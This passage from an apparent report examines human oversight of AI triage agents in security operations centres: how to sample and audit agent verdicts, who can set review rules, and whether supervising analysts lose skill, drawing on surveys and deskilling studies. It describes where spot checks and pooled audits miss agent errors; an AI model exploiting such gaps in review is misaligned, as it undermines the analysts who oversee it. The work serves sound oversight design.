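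Spot checks are the weakest of the four depths of review for catching wrong dismissals. A check of the agent's riskiest step cannot cover a step the agent never took, such as searching the mailbox. A submarine's crew may be unable to get outside help when it is busiest, because the submarine may have to stay silent. An ordinary SOC can usually reach outside help if someone has paid for it.

### Who would set the rules

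Each of these methods replaces many small judgements with a few large ones. Deciding that an agent may close login alerts without human review requires knowing how intruders get in, how often the agent is wrong about such alerts and which accounts the business depends on. It also requires enough statistics to recognise that 150 correct verdicts in a row are weak evidence of reliability. Auditing a sample is also demanding because the auditor has to reinvestigate cases that look finished. Many junior analysts can spot an odd login but cannot do either job.

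No survey has counted the people who can set good rules for which actions need review. They may be scarce, since many SOC staff use AI without an agreed arrangement and certification exams barely test supervision. This is a problem for the view that SOCs should redesign oversight around selective review, because a SOC with too few good reviewers may have even fewer people who can set those rules.

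Supporters can reply that a few such specialists can serve many SOCs. Intezer's analysts already check the AI's work for its customers, and Conklin and colleagues' sailor would call on a specialist cell ashore. Sharing specialists makes particular sense for sampling, because supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 verdicts regardless of how many the agent gives in total. If 20 companies use the same agent, each can contribute 150 verdicts, which at ten minutes each takes 25 hours of work per company instead of 500.

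The pooled sample would be good at revealing mistakes the agent makes everywhere, such as misreading phone confirmations, but poor at revealing those peculiar to one company. If 150 verdicts from one company contained no mistakes, the error rate there could still be as high as about 2%, or 90 mistakes a day at 4,500 verdicts a day. The old note about the Warsaw server exists in only one company's agent, so it would probably never appear in the pooled sample.

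Remote specialists would also struggle to recognise it, because they lack local knowledge. A specialist serving 20 companies is unlikely to know which servers each one has closed. Specialists employed by the vendor would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be reviewing their own company's work.

The reply therefore applies best to the general part of the job. Shared specialists could test each new version of the agent, design the samples and propose limits. Each company would still need someone who knows its network well enough to adjust those limits and audit local cases. Even that would strain a small SOC, because at ten minutes per verdict, reviewing 5% of 4,500 daily verdicts takes nearly five of the about seven shifts a typical team of ten can fill each day.

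## Whether analysts who supervise agents keep their skills

The person who audits an agent's closed cases today probably learned the job before agents arrived, by investigating alerts. Many people in security doubt that the next generation will learn it as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. Judging an investigation takes the skill of doing one.
2. Analysts built that skill through routine triage.
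3. Agents now do the routine triage.
4. Future overseers may therefore lack the skill.

Experienced analysts who supervise agents may lose skill through lack of practice, a problem that researchers call deskilling and that Bainbridge warned about in 1983. New analysts may never acquire the skill, though this problem would take longer to appear. If a SOC of ten experienced analysts replaces two of them with newcomers each year, it will take five years to run out of analysts who learned without agents.

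### Testing the steps

The first step holds for some of the worst mistakes. Someone who has never searched a mailbox for forwarding rules is unlikely to notice that the agent didn't search for them. The step is weaker for simple factual checks, since almost anyone can find out whether the company still has a server in Warsaw.

*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the second step used to work. A junior analyst handled the same phishing lure dozens of times, learned what normal looks like, and so began to notice when something was wrong. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the security company Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. Work can be tedious and hold back a promotion while still teaching something, so this finding doesn't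 settle whether much of that work taught very little. At the SOC whose customer sold drop tables, the first few false alarms probably taught an analyst about that customer, but by the hundredth the analyst was probably learning only to dismiss them. A newcomer may therefore need a few hundred varied cases more than thousands of similar ones.

The third step is only partly true so far. Swimlane, which sells AI software for SOCs, surveyed 500 US and UK security workers in August and September 2026, all at organisations already using AI. Only about a third said AI had saved them time reviewing and triaging alerts, according to *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026). In ISC2's May 2026 survey, 35% of respondents spent less time on hands-on tasks because of AI, but 32% spent more. In the same survey, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their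 workplace and 36% said it hadn't. The fourth step is therefore mostly a forecast, but agents are spreading fast enough that it is worth taking seriously.

### Happy analysts who may not be learning

In the Swimlane survey, 88% of respondents said AI had improved their job satisfaction, 62% said it was helping them develop their skills, and 24% said it was limiting their skill development. Satisfaction had risen for 92% of those who said AI was helping and 91% of those who said it was limiting them, so a manager who asks only about job satisfaction will not find out whose skill development AI is limiting.

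The 62% may also be learning skills other than investigation. Nearly six in ten respondents said AI had created opportunities to practise strategic decision-making, which is useful but doesn't teach analysts to read a login record. Muncaster reports that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. That figure measures confidence rather than skill, and it is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

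### Fewer first jobs, or different ones

Among Swimlane's respondents, 47% expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, with 37% expecting employers to demand more of beginners and 10% expecting juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialist jobs in overseeing, validating and coordinating AI.

ISC2's respondents were similarly divided: 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, and 53% thought it was creating new kinds of entry-level role. Both could be true if employers are hiring fewer beginners to read alerts and some to check agents. But beginners hired to check agents would need the skill that reading alerts used to teach.

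These are opinions, but hiring data point in a similar direction. SC Media reports that senior-titled security roles in the G7 economies grew by 65% in the AI Workforce Consortium's data, while junior roles grew by 5.9%. In these figures, junior roles are still growing in number but make up a shrinking share. SC Media also reports that entry-level analysts topped the list of roles that organisations had reduced because of AI, at 32%, in the 2026 SANS and GIAC workforce survey. Those reductions include hiring freezes and merged roles as well as layoffs.

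### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, when the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it.

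The study compared two periods without a control group, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

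A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but almost all of the apparent gain over 31.9% arose because the doctors with low detection rates did few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The results are consistent with a small loss among the experienced doctors, but probably not with one as large as in Poland.

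Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This is only partly reassuring for a SOC, because an analyst who works with an agent every day is more like the Polish doctors. Both studies also measured how well doctors did the task alone, and an analyst who has become slower at investigating might still be good at checking the agent's work.

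### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn a new skill less well when AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

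According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like overseeing an agent. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from their own mistakes. They typically ran into and had to fix three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

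How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
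| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. In the Manchester case, asking the agent why an intruder would create a forwarding rule resembles the more successful approaches, while asking it to confirm its verdict resembles the least successful one.

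The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because they require even less of the user than the chat assistant in the experiment did.

The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience, and more than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years. A senior analyst who relies on an agent while learning a new cloud system might learn less too. The programmers had some sense of the problem, since those without AI reported learning more. That makes it harder to dismiss the 24% of Swimlane's respondents who said AI was limiting their skills.

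### Whether an agent can teach

An agent could also teach analysts. A novice can ask it at any hour, without bothering a colleague, why four refusals followed by an acceptance look suspicious. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 61% of those who had no assistant, and most of it remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they lost access.

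In other trials with 1,222 people in total, AI improved people's performance while they had it, but they later performed about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. A little evidence from medicine suggests that novices can learn with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

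A SOC agent is difficult to learn from because it has normally investigated the alert and reached a verdict before the analyst has formed a question. To use it for teaching, a SOC could hide the verdict on some cases until the newcomer has written one, then let the newcomer question the agent about any differences. A senior colleague would still need to review some of these discussions, because an agent that relied on the old note about the Warsaw server would give a clear but wrong explanation of why the login was harmless.

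### Keeping people in practice

Simulated incidents could teach some things better than live triage did. In the large SOC where one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, an analyst investigating 48 alerts a shift would see a real attack about once every 208 shifts, or roughly once a year, while a trainer could present ten simulated ones in a week. Simulations are less good at teaching what is normal for a particular company, unless the trainer builds them from the company's old alerts. They also rarely include calls to irritated employees to ask about details such as a phone confirmation.

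Working some shifts without AI is the most direct way to keep experienced analysts in practice, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it is enough. The doctors in that study did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular practice alone did not prevent it. Practice may work better in a SOC because the team can compare an analyst's verdict with the agent's the same day, while a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no immediate correction.

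Reserving individual cases for analysts would also be safer than reserving whole shifts, because attacks could happen while the agent is off. If each analyst investigated two randomly chosen alerts per shift before seeing the agent's verdict, and each alert took ten minutes, the work would take up about 4% of an eight-hour shift. A SOC with seven analyst shifts a day would complete 14 such cases daily and reach 3,000 in about seven months, which would also help measure the agent's error rate. Most random alerts are harmless and routine, however, so analysts would still need simulations to practise handling attacks.

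Rotation gives analysts varied investigative work, such as reviewing verdicts, hunting for intruders and writing detection rules. Muncaster reports that 44% of SOCs in the Abnormal AI survey were developing plans to move tier 1 analysts from triage into tier 2 and 3 work. That could give current junior analysts more demanding practice, but it doesn't provide a first job for the people who would have followed them.

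Security Magazine proposes combining apprenticeships with structured training and supervised work with AI, so that newcomers still have a route to senior jobs. The experiment with programmers suggests that the supervision should include time for apprentices to make mistakes and fix them before an agent or a colleague steps in.

Whichever measures a SOC chooses, it will need to test analysts without the agent occasionally. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that someone who uses AI to support practice can produce the same work as someone who uses it to avoid practice. Two junior analysts could likewise close the same number of cases with equally good reports, even if only one of them could have investigated the Warsaw login alone.

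All of this takes up senior staff's time, and the employer may not benefit, because an apprentice can leave after two years of training for a competitor offering slightly more money. SANS (2026) found that organisations were hiring senior professionals to meet immediate needs instead of developing junior ones, even though expert and senior posts were among the hardest to fill. A company can save money this way only as long as other employers keep training the people it hopes to hire.
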